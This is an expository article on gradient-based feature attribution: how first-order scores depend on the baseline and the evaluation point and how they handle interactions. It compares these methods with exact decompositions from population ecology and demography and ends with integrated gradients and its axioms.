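# Gradient-based feature attribution: dependence on the reference point, treatment of interactions, and validation

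## What first-order attribution computes

Feature attribution explains a mathematical model's output for a particular input by giving each feature a number, called an attribution or score, for its share of that output. Features can be parts of the input, such as pixels in an image, words in a sentence, or survival rates in a model of an animal population. In work on the inside of language models, they can be components of the model itself. Many methods compute the scores from partial derivatives, mainly because derivatives take little computation. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network gives the derivatives for all its features, whereas altering the features one at a time requires a new run of the model for each.

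Critics make two complaints about derivative-based methods. The first is that the scores depend on the reference point, so two analysts can report different explanations for the same model and input. The second is that the scores miss effects that arise only when several features act together. Both complaints are hard to settle on a large network because nobody has a list of correct scores to check against. Without such a list, it is also unclear how anyone could tell whether an attribution is right. Working through a product of two numbers by hand partly settles the two complaints.

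### Slopes and shares

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the slope of the output f for small changes in x₁, with every other feature held fixed. The first-order attribution of x₁ is this slope multiplied by the change in x₁, which approximates the feature's share of the change in output. If the slope is 3 and x₁ has increased by 2, its attribution is 6.

Slopes and shares can rank the same features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slope for the second investment is nearly ten times larger, so a new dollar should go there. But someone who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will end up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from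 the first. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the products of slope and amount invested a global one. Because the slopes in this model are constant, there is little dispute about the shares once the reference point is having invested nothing. The shares are harder to settle when a slope changes between the reference point and the input.

### The Taylor expansion

Write x for the explained input, x′ for the input with which one compares it, and Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ for the change in feature i. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem expands the change in output around x′:

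f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ fᵢ Δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ fᵢᵢ Δᵢ² + Σ fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ (over pairs i < j) + terms of third and higher order

At the point x′, fᵢ is the slope in feature i, fᵢᵢ is the rate at which that slope changes with feature i, and fᵢⱼ is the rate at which it changes with feature j. First-order attribution keeps only the first sum and assigns fᵢ Δᵢ to feature i. It drops the curvature in each feature on its own (the second sum), the joint terms for pairs (the third), and all higher-order terms.

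The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has the single-feature curvatures on its diagonal and the pairwise terms off it. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) builds on this division by rewriting fourteen attribution methods as rules for assigning Taylor terms to features. A diagonal term clearly belongs to one feature, but a term such as fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ involves two, and a first-order method at x′ assigns it to neither.

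Expanding around the explained input x is as legitimate as expanding around the reference x′, but it reverses the sign of the second-order terms in f(x) − f(x′). So for a quadratic function, if the gradient at one point underestimates this difference, the gradient at the other overestimates it.

### Baseline and evaluation point

"Reference point" can mean either the baseline or the evaluation point, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them. The baseline, x′, is the input with which the explained input is compared. It determines the change in output to be explained and how much each feature has changed. The evaluation point is where the gradient is computed, which may be the baseline, the explained input or a point in between.

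*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) distinguishes the reference point x′ from the point x₀ where the slopes are taken. It considers any attribution rule that is linear in the model, gives zero to features with no effect on the output, and produces scores that sum to f(x) − f(x′). For a twice-differentiable model and any choice of x₀, the scores from such a rule equal the slopes at x₀ times the changes x − x′, plus the scores the rule gives to the Taylor remainder. If the features range between 0 and 1 and small changes in the model do not change the scores too much, the size of the remainder's scores has an upper bound proportional to the maximum size of the Hessian. When the Hessian is zero everywhere, the model is linear and the choice of x₀ makes no difference, but when it is large, the bound allows large errors in first-order scores.

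Attributions with different baselines explain different changes in the model's output, so they may disagree and both be right. If they differ only in where the gradient is evaluated, they are estimates of the same change, and their totals can be checked against its true value.

### What counts as an interaction

Take two features that each go from 0 to 1. The first alone changes the output by f(1,0) − f(0,0), the second alone by f(0,1) − f(0,0), and both together by f(1,1) − f(0,0). The interaction is what remains of the joint effect after one subtracts the two separate effects:

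f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

In game theory, this four-corner difference is called the Harsanyi dividend of the pair. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove that it equals the sum of the Taylor terms of all orders at the baseline that contain both features and no others. The off-diagonal entry of the Hessian gives only the lowest-order term. For f = x₁·x₂², every entry of the Hessian at (0,0) is zero, yet the four-corner difference is 1. The interaction is entirely third-order, so a second-order correction at the baseline would recover none of it.

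The size of an interaction also depends on the baseline. For f = x₁·x₂ and the input (1,1), the interaction is 1 from the baseline (0,0), 0 from (1,0) because x₁ does not change, and −1 from (2,0). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same product to show how the baseline affects scores. Integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, gives each feature 1/2 from (0,0), but gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ from (1,0). Sarpong and Commey consider each answer valid for its own baseline. That seems right, because only x₂ changes between (1,0) and the input, so only x₂ could have changed the output.

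### A product worked by hand

For f = x₁·x₂, moving from the baseline (0,0) to the input (1,1) raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0, so the entire increase comes from their interaction. The slope in x₁ is the current value of x₂, and vice versa. Both features change by 1, so each feature's score equals its slope.

| Evaluation point | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | True change |
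|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End, (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Midpoint, (1/2,1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

If the slopes are taken at the start, the attributions omit the interaction. If they are taken at the end, the attributions count it twice, once under each feature, because near (1,1) the output responds fully to either factor. So the complaint that first-order methods lose interactions is correct only for some evaluation points.

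A wrong sum can come from curvature in a single feature as well as from interaction between features, so it does not by itself show interaction. For example, f = x₁² has only one feature, and as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, its first-order score is 0 with the gradient taken at the start, 2 at the end and 1 at the midpoint. The product x₁x₂ gives the same sums when both features go from 0 to 1.

The midpoint gradient gives the exact change in output here because the slope rises linearly along the path. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal some number t, and the output is t². The slope is 2t, which rises from 0 to 2, so its average is its value at the midpoint, 1. Multiplying that average by the change in t, also 1, gives the true change in output. The same holds for every quadratic function. The input and the baseline lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint,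 so the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion around the midpoint are equal at the two ends and cancel when one output is subtracted from the other.

The third-order terms do not cancel. For f = x₁·x₂², the slopes are x₂² and 2·x₁·x₂, which equal 1/4 and 1/2 at the midpoint. They sum to 3/4, but the true change is 1. Along the line, the output is t³ and its slope is 3t², which rises slowly at first and then quickly, so the slope at the midpoint is below the average slope.

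Larger groups make this worse. In a toy scene classifier from Deng and colleagues, the score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. Going from an empty room to one with all three objects raises the score by 5. If the variables are treated as continuous, the slopes in the empty room are 3 for book and 0 for desk and lamp. In the full room they are 5, 2 and 2, which sum to 9 because the three-way effect of 2 is counted three times. At the midpoint they are 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 4.5. For a plain product of ten features, each going from 0 to 1, the midpoint scores add up to about 2 percent of the true change.

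### Completeness

An attribution is complete if its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues list other names for this property, including "summation to delta", from the DeepLIFT method, and "efficiency", from cooperative game theory. Completeness is always relative to a particular baseline. In the table above, only the midpoint scores are complete.

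Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. For the product, (1/2, 1/2) is complete, and so are (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7). Symmetry is a reason to prefer the even split, since the two factors play identical roles, but x₁·x₂² has no such symmetry. Its midpoint scores add up to a quarter less than the required total, and completeness does not determine which feature should get the missing quarter.

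### Four gradient methods and their references

The plain gradient, usually called a saliency map in image work, is the slope of the output at the explained input, often with the sign removed. It uses no baseline. It describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input and does not divide a total among the features. Ancona and colleagues point out that removing the sign hides whether a feature counts for or against the output.

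Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the partial derivative for that feature: xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. The baseline is implicitly zero, since xᵢ equals xᵢ − 0. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the score as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The gradient is still evaluated at the input being explained. Sarpong and Commey call the score the first-order term of an expansion around the origin, but their own formula contradicts this. For the product x₁x₂ at (1,1), such an expansion would give (0,0), whereas gradient times input gives (1,1).

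Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses zero as the reference point, and that zero can be arbitrary. If a model's output rises by 2 for every degree of temperature, the score of temperature at 20 degrees Celsius is 40. If the same temperature is recorded in kelvins, the score is about 586, though the slope and the prediction have not changed. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) likewise distinguishes plain gradients, which are unaffected by shifts of this sort, from methods with reference points, whose results depend on the reference chosen.

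DeepLIFT uses an explicit baseline, a reference input supplied by the user. It runs the network on this input and records the activation of every unit. At each nonlinear unit, it then replaces the derivative with the difference in the unit's output from the reference divided by the difference in its input, and chains these ratios back to the features. Each ratio spans the whole interval between the reference and actual values, so there is no single evaluation point.

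The advantage is clear where a gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. When both inputs are −1, the unit is off and both gradients are zero, but the output is 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the reference input (0,0). DeepLIFT assigns one third of the −0.4 difference to the first input and two thirds to the second. For a product of two activations, Shrikumar and colleagues multiply the change in each factor by the other factor's value halfway between reference and input, which is the midpoint rule worked out above. Ancona and colleagues show that without such a rule, DeepLIFT's scores no longer sum to the change in output on a product of two ReLUs. The user still has to choose the reference, and the later paper on the method, *Learning Important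 Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), lists how to compute a good one from data as an open question.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's amount among the units that feed it, in proportion to their weighted activations. LRP has no explicit baseline or derivative, but Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of it equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the derivative. DeepLIFT uses the same ratio when the reference is zero at every unit.

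In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, this version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. If the network also has no constant bias terms, the scores are complete relative to the zero baseline. Gradient times input can therefore be complete for a model that is far from linear, although Sarpong and Commey restrict completeness to linear models. The hidden zero is a problem for sigmoid units, S-shaped functions that output 1/2 when their input is 0, because the ratio of output to input grows very large near zero. In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, the scores concentrated on a few features and stopped being meaningful.

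## First-order attribution compared with exact answers in ecology

Population ecologists have used first-order attribution since 1989. Their models often have only a few features, so they can change the features in every combination and calculate the exact effects. Comparing these effects with first-order scores shows how much the scores depend on the reference point and how much of the interaction between features they leave out.

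### Life table response experiments

A life table response experiment (LTRE) compares two populations of a species, such as one in clean water and one in polluted water. It splits the difference between their growth rates into contributions from the vital rates, which are the rates of survival, growth and reproduction at each stage of life. The growth rate, λ, is the factor by which a population multiplies each year in the long run, so a λ of 1.05 means growth of 5 percent a year and a λ below 1 means decline. The ecologist Hal Caswell devised the method. Caswell (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis*, traces its name, which he calls awkward, to toxicology experiments in which researchers recorded mortality and fertility in laboratory populations exposed to a harmful substance. The method works just as well for populations that nobody has experimented on.

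The calculation is the first-order attribution of the previous section, with vital rates as the features:

λ(treatment) − λ(reference) ≈ Σᵢ (slope of λ in rate i) × (difference in rate i)

Caswell distinguishes this backward-looking analysis from the forward-looking use of slopes alone, which matches the earlier distinction between shares and slopes. *An exact version of Life Table Response Experiment analysis* (Hernández, Ellner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a plant whose population growth rate responds strongly to the survival of seeds in the soil. If seed survival barely differs between two populations, it explains little of the difference in their growth rates.

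The analyst must also choose where to take the slopes. Caswell reports that the midpoint between the two sets of rates gives good results, and Hernández and colleagues recommend it as the most accurate choice in general.

### A polluted population

Hernández and colleagues work through an example of a species with two stages, juveniles and adults. In a control population, each adult produces 3 juveniles a year, 0.6 of juveniles survive to become adults, and 0.9 of adults survive another year. In a population exposed to a pollutant, the three rates are 1, 0.35 and 0.5.

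Write f for fertility, s for juvenile survival and a for adult survival. Next year's juveniles number f times this year's adults, and next year's adults number s times this year's juveniles plus a times this year's adults. Once the population has settled into constant proportions, both groups multiply by λ every year, which gives λ² = aλ + sf. The positive solution is

λ = ½ (a + √(a² + 4sf))

The control population has a λ of 1.865 and grows by about 87 percent a year, while the polluted one has a λ of 0.892 and shrinks by about 11 percent. The change to explain is −0.973. (Hernández and colleagues print −0.98, the difference between the two rounded growth rates.)

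Differentiating the formula gives slopes of s/R for fertility, f/R for juvenile survival and λ/R for adult survival, where R is the square root in the formula. Multiplying each slope by the change in its rate gives these scores:

| Slopes taken at | Fertility | Juvenile survival | Adult survival | Sum | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.424 | −0.265 | −0.264 | −0.953 | −0.973 |
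| Polluted population | −0.545 | −0.195 | −0.278 | −1.017 | −0.973 |
| Midpoint | −0.459 | −0.241 | −0.268 | −0.968 | −0.973 |

The scores depend on where the slopes are evaluated. Fertility's score is 29 percent larger with the polluted population's slopes than with the control's. The two survival rates have almost equal scores at the control, but at the polluted population adult survival's score is 43 percent larger than juvenile survival's. Fertility ranks first in every row, so the choice of row doesn't matter to an ecologist who only wants to know the most important rate.

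All three sums are within 5 percent of the true change, and the midpoint sum is within about half a percent. A first-order analysis of this population looks accurate when judged by the sums alone.

### Exact effects of the pollutant

To calculate the exact effects, Hernández and colleagues start from the control population and change its rates to their polluted values, first one at a time and then in combination. This requires calculating λ for hypothetical populations. Lowering fertility alone changes λ by −0.519, and lowering juvenile survival alone changes it by −0.296. If the two effects were additive, lowering both would change λ by −0.815. The actual joint change is −0.672, so the interaction is +0.143.

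The interaction is positive because λ depends on fertility and juvenile survival through their product. Losing newborns lowers λ less if fewer of them would have survived to adulthood anyway. Hernández and colleagues argue that a decomposition without this term is biologically incomplete, since the pollutant's two effects partly overlap.

With the slopes taken at the control, the first-order sum is nearly right because two errors offset each other. The slope of λ with respect to fertility gets steeper as fertility falls, so multiplying the initial slope by the whole change gives −0.424, while the exact effect of fertility alone is −0.519. Across all three rates, first-order scores understate the single effects by a total of 0.113. They also omit interactions totaling +0.093, which reduces the error in the sum to 0.020.

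The midpoint scores also have no separate interaction term, but their sum is accurate for a different reason. The slope for fertility is calculated with juvenile survival halfway through its decline, so it includes about half of the interaction between the two, and the slope for juvenile survival includes about the other half. The midpoint scores therefore account for most of the interaction in the total, but a reader could not tell from them that there was an interaction.

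### The baseline of an exact analysis

An exact method still needs a baseline. The effects above start from the control, but one can also start from the polluted population and restore its rates, or use the average of the two sets of rates. With the average as the baseline, the effect of a rate is the change in λ when that rate goes from its control value to its polluted value while the others stay at their averages.

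The table gives the exact effects for all three baselines. The signs in the second column are reversed so that every column describes the same fall in λ.

| Effect | From control | From polluted population | From average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | −0.519 | −0.412 | −0.471 |
| Juvenile survival | −0.296 | −0.172 | −0.243 |
| Adult survival | −0.250 | −0.301 | −0.267 |
| Fertility and juvenile survival | +0.143 | −0.138 | +0.015 |
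| Fertility and adult survival | −0.032 | +0.037 | −0.004 |
| Juvenile and adult survival | −0.014 | +0.019 | −0.001 |
| All three | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Sum | −0.973 | −0.973 | −0.973 |

Every column is exact, yet juvenile survival matters more than adult survival when measured from the control population and less when measured from the polluted one. Exact effects, like gradients, can therefore depend on the reference point. Measured from the control, the effect of juvenile survival is the damage the pollutant would do if it harmed only juveniles. Measured from the polluted population, it is the benefit of protecting only juveniles while the rest of the damage continued, which is what someone planning a partial clean-up would want to know.

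Hernández and colleagues call an analysis directional if it uses one of the observed populations as the baseline, and symmetric if it uses their average. They recommend a directional analysis when one population is a natural standard, such as the control in an experiment, and a symmetric one when neither population has a special status, as with two similar lakes. Their software for the statistics language R, exactLTRE, offers both. Its manual, Hernandez (2025), *An Exact Method for Life Table Response Experiment (LTRE) Analysis*, explains that the symmetric version is the default because most population models come from field data rather than controlled experiments.

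The symmetric version also makes simple interactions disappear. For the product x₁·x₂ between (0,0) and (1,1), each factor goes from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1/2. Each has an effect of 1/2, so the two effects add up to the whole change and the interaction is 0. Measured from (0,0), the interaction is 1. In the last column above, the interaction between fertility and juvenile survival similarly shrinks from 0.143 to 0.015. An interaction that is near zero in a symmetric analysis can therefore be large when measured from the control.

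In public health, the choice of reference can also change the conclusion drawn from an exact method. Cheng, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups*, studied deaths from accidental falls in China, which rose from 64,102 in 1990 to 134,773 in 2017. They used two established methods to divide the rise among population size, age structure and the death rate at each age. One of these methods attributes 32,030 of the additional deaths to the change in age structure when 1990 is the reference, and 61,226 when 2017 is. The contribution of the change in death rates goes from 18,079 additional deaths to 2,096 fewer.

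This happens because the method assigns each interaction entirely to one factor. Cheng and colleagues instead split each two-way interaction equally between its factors and the three-way interaction equally among all three. Swapping the reference then reverses the signs of the contributions but does not change their sizes. Their method attributes 46,032 of the additional deaths to age structure and 9,183 to death rates.

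For the polluted population, sharing interactions equally gives −0.465 for fertility, −0.233 for juvenile survival and −0.275 for adult survival. The midpoint gradient scores are within 0.01 of these values, so they approximate equal sharing well here. They are a poor approximation of what each kind of damage would do alone.

Cheng and colleagues hold that a reliable method's results must not depend on which population is chosen as the reference. This requirement makes sense for comparing two countries or two lakes. It is harder to defend for a controlled experiment, because adding damage to a healthy population and removing damage from a sick one are different interventions, and there is no reason their effects should match.

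### How large the errors are in practice

Hernández and colleagues also compared first-order and exact analyses across two public databases of population models, COMADRE for animals and COMPADRE for plants. They ran 186 analyses for animals, of which 97 were fixed designs, and 1,487 for plants, of which 643 were fixed designs. Fixed designs explain the difference in λ between two particular populations. The rest were random designs, which explain the variance of λ across a set of populations. The first-order method for random designs multiplies slopes by the variances and covariances of the rates, so it includes some pairwise terms that the fixed design lacks.

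Their measure of overall error, E, compares the two methods term by term:

E = Σ |exact term − first-order term|

The sum covers all single effects, all two-way and three-way interactions, and one term that combines every interaction of four or more rates. If the first-order method omits an interaction, the first-order term for that interaction counts as zero. Taking absolute values prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling. In a fixed design, E is in the same units as λ.

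Most animal errors in fixed designs were small, with 72 percent below 0.05, but only 41 percent of plant errors were 0.05 or less. The largest errors in these designs were 4.63 for animals, in a study of pollutants and the laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and 2.27 for plants, in an experiment that kept herbivores away from a species of lupine. Since a λ of 1 means a constant population, errors this large make the individual scores useless. In random designs, where the numbers are generally smaller, 79 percent of animal analyses and 41 percent of plant analyses had errors below 0.01, but one analysis of a prairie coneflower had an error of 5.9.

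Errors were larger when the two populations differed more, as expected of a Taylor approximation. The correlation between E and the total difference in rates was 0.53 for animal fixed designs and 0.38 for plants. A small difference between populations therefore gives some, but limited, reassurance that the approximation is accurate.

Hernández and colleagues split E into two parts. Approximation error is the error in the single effects and any other terms that both methods contain. Truncation error comes from the interactions that the first-order method leaves out. In fixed designs for plants, overall error had a correlation of 0.97 with truncation error and only 0.27 with approximation error, so omitted interactions were the main source of error. For animals the correlations were 0.94 and 0.86, which separate the two causes much less clearly. In random designs both contributed about equally.

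These results probably understate the loss of interactions in controlled experiments, because Hernández and colleagues used the symmetric exact version throughout. In the polluted population, the midpoint scores have an E of 0.036 against the symmetric effects, which would place them among the small errors, but an E of 0.33 against the exact effects from the control. Hernández and colleagues classified 58 percent of the animal fixed designs and 36 percent of the plant ones as suited to a directional analysis. One of these designs compared ground squirrels before and after an experimental reduction in their density, and its contributions differed substantially between the symmetric and directional versions.

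The databases also limit the analysis because they store only the entries of each population's matrix, the table of rates from which ecologists calculate λ. One entry may be a product of several rates. If an entry multiplies the chance of surviving by the chance of growing to the next size, the analysis treats the product as a single feature and can't separate out the interaction between survival and growth. Hernández and colleagues say that analysts should probably decompose λ into the underlying rates when they know those rates.

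### How many interactions an analysis needs

The number of possible interactions doubles with every additional feature. Three rates require 8 values of λ, one for each combination, and thirty require more than a billion. The exactLTRE software can calculate every interaction for up to thirty varying entries. If it stops at three-way terms, it can in principle handle up to 2,289. With that restriction, the largest case in the meta-analysis, which had 59 entries, took a few minutes on a desktop computer.

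Stopping at three-way interactions was usually enough. Among analyses with at least four varying entries, interactions of four or more rates made up at least a tenth of the total in only 3 percent of animal fixed designs, 6 percent of plant fixed designs and 4 percent of animal random designs. Plant random designs were the exception, with these higher-order interactions exceeding a tenth of the variance in 32 percent of cases and half of the variance in 13 percent. A small higher-order total may still contain large terms that cancel each other out.

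The encouraging part of this result concerns exact calculations that include pairs and triples, so it does not support leaving interactions out altogether, as the first-order fixed design does. That design is still used, for example in *Maternal effect senescence and caloric restriction interact to affect fitness*, which takes the slopes at the average of a well-fed and an underfed population, and in *Microclimate drives demographic compensation in a narrow endemic tropical species*, which compares a plant's populations in open and shrubby vegetation.

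### Why a correct sum can mislead

Before the exact method existed, ecologists sometimes checked an LTRE by comparing the sum of its scores with the true change in λ. This check is convenient because it needs only the first-order scores and the two growth rates. However, Hernández and colleagues found that it is a poor indicator of the individual scores' accuracy. The correlation between the relative error of the sum and the overall error E ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 across the four groups of analyses.

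A comparison of a sand olive population on a disturbed slope with one in a protected open habitat shows that first-order scores can sum to nearly the right total even when some of them are wrong. The scores summed to within 2.2 percent of the true difference in λ, yet E was 1.09. The exact analysis contained larger single effects, partly offset by negative interactions. The first-order method understated two of the four largest single effects and omitted the interactions, so its total was almost the same. An ecologist who relied on the sum would have underestimated those two effects and concluded that the rates acted independently.

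A good analysis can also fail the check. In the ground squirrel study, large positive and negative effects almost cancelled, so the single effects summed to about a hundredth of the size of the individual effects, and the first-order sum had the wrong sign. The individual scores still agreed closely with the symmetric exact ones, and an ecologist would have drawn much the same conclusions from either. When the true total is close to zero, dividing by it makes even a small error look very large, and one analysis of garlic mustard had a relative error of 674,042 percent.

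### Repeating the first-order step

Taking many short first-order steps instead of one long one removes the error in the sum. The analyst divides the straight line between the two sets of rates into equal intervals, takes the slopes at the midpoint of each interval, multiplies them by the changes in the rates across it, and adds up the results for each rate. Riffe (2024) provides this procedure in DemoDecomp, an R package for demographers. According to the documentation for its *ltre* function, a single interval gives the ordinary midpoint LTRE, and more intervals give any precision the user wants. The default is 20 intervals.

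In the polluted population, the scores sum to −0.968 with one interval, −0.971 with two and −0.972 with four. The true change is −0.973. As the intervals shrink, the scores approach −0.467 for fertility, −0.238 for juvenile survival and −0.269 for adult survival.

These limits are integrals of the slopes along the line. Demographers reached the same kind of integral by another route. Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher (2008), in *A Decomposition Method Based on a Model of Continuous Change*, assume that all the rates change continuously between two populations, along a real dimension such as time or a hypothetical one. *Evaluation of age-specific causes of death*, which applies the method to Italian life expectancy from 1960 to 2015, writes the contribution of rate i as

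cᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

with the integral running from the rate's first value to its last. The contributions sum exactly to the change in f. If all the rates move along a straight line, xᵢ changes at the constant speed Δᵢ, and the integral becomes Δᵢ times the average slope along the line. This is the formula for integrated gradients, with one population as the baseline and the other as the explained input.

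Taking more steps makes the sum exact but doesn't give the interactions as separate terms. In the limit, the scores for the polluted population still split the +0.143 interaction between fertility and juvenile survival, much as the single midpoint step did. These scores are close to the equal shares of −0.465, −0.233 and −0.275, but not identical.

The scores also depend on the path. The documentation of *ltre* suggests taking logarithms of the rates if they should change by equal proportions rather than equal amounts. For the polluted population, this changes the scores only slightly, to −0.472, −0.231 and −0.270. A more abrupt path makes a bigger difference. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* (Jdanov, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2017) describes stepwise replacement. This method changes one rate after another and credits each with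 the resulting change in the output. Its scores also sum exactly to the total, but juvenile survival in the polluted population gets −0.153 if it changes right after fertility and −0.310 if right after adult survival. Jdanov and colleagues report that the order makes only a minor difference when demographers replace death rates age by age.

Even then, contributions to successive changes need not add up. Jdanov and colleagues compare male life expectancy in England and Wales with that in the United States. Death rates at ages 40 to 59 accounted for 0.50 years of the gap in 1980 and 0.92 years in 2010, an increase of 0.42. Over the same period, this age group contributed 1.59 years to the rise in life expectancy in England and Wales and 1.29 years to the rise in the United States, a difference of 0.30. The two figures differ because the effect of the death rate at one age depends on the rates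 at all other ages, which also changed.

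## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many for the exact analysis that ecologists use. Splitting one long first-order step into many short ones remains practical because the work depends on the number of steps rather than the number of features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied this procedure to neural networks and called it integrated gradients (IG). Economists already knew it as the Aumann-Shapley method, which divides the cost of a joint project among its participants.

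### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure that IG repairs with a function of one feature:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for all larger values of x. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output by 1. But the slope at the input is zero, so a first-order score that uses this slope is also zero. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the output no longer responds to small changes in a feature that helped to produce it.

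Moving the evaluation point does not solve the problem. The slope at the baseline is 1, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives a score of 2, twice the true change. The midpoint, which worked well for the polluted population, is unreliable here. The true change is 1 for both an input of 3 and an input of 1.5. For the input of 3, the midpoint is 1.5, where the function is flat, so the score is 0. For the input of 1.5, the midpoint is 0.75, where the slope is 1, so the score is 1.5.

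Saturation also occurs in large image classifiers. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They gradually blended a black image into a photograph and recorded the network's output for the correct class. The output rose while the image was still dark, then barely changed. The gradient at the original photograph therefore reveals little about which pixels produced the rise.

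### Averaging the slope along a line

IG replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example with an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

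The scores are complete for any number of features, and the proof is short. Let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the IG scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. ReLU networks have kinks where it does not, but a line usually crosses these at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the exception of max(x₁, x₂), where the line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the kink for its whole length, so IG is undefined. Replacing the kink with a smooth curve gives each feature a score of 1/2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that when the line does not run along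 a kink, the scores of such smoothed networks converge to the IG scores of the original network.

### Computing the scores

Averaging the gradient at equally spaced points on the line approximates the integral. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, the last point is the input itself, so a single step multiplies each feature's gradient at the input by that feature's change from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, this is the same as gradient times input.

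For the product x₁·x₂ between (0,0) and (1,1), 20 steps give each feature a score of 0.525, so the sum is 1.05, which is 5 percent too high. With 300 steps the sum is 1.003. Taking the slopes at the midpoint of each interval, as demographers' software does, gives exactly 1 for this function with any number of steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5 percent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the true change in output and adding steps if the two don't match. This check can detect too few steps but not an unsuitable baseline, because IG is complete for every baseline.

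### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues had no list of correct scores to test IG against, so they defended it by showing that it satisfies axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the saturation example. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, the only feature that changed receives the whole change in output.

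Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to have the same scores. DeepLIFT violates it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give equal outputs. Their output is 1 at the input (3,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's ratios give 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the two networks apply their ReLUs in different places. Both pairs of scores are complete, since each adds up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.

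Many other methods satisfy these axioms. Path methods follow a route from the baseline to the input, which may be curved or angular. At each point they multiply every feature's slope by that feature's movement, and they sum these products along the route to get the feature's score. The proof of completeness works for all path methods, so the choice of a straight line needs a separate justification. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input.

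The claim is wrong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a counterexample by Lerma and Lucas, in which the path is straight if two features equal each other at both the start and the end, and bends otherwise. The symmetry axiom applies only to the first case, so it cannot rule out this choice of path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding an axiom about units. The scores must stay the same when a feature's units change in both the baseline and the input, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs between the baseline and the input, an analyst can then rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. All the features now have equal values at each end, so the symmetry axiom requires a straight line. The line stays straight after converting back to the original units. Among methods that follow a single path without reversing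 the direction of any feature, only IG satisfies both axioms.

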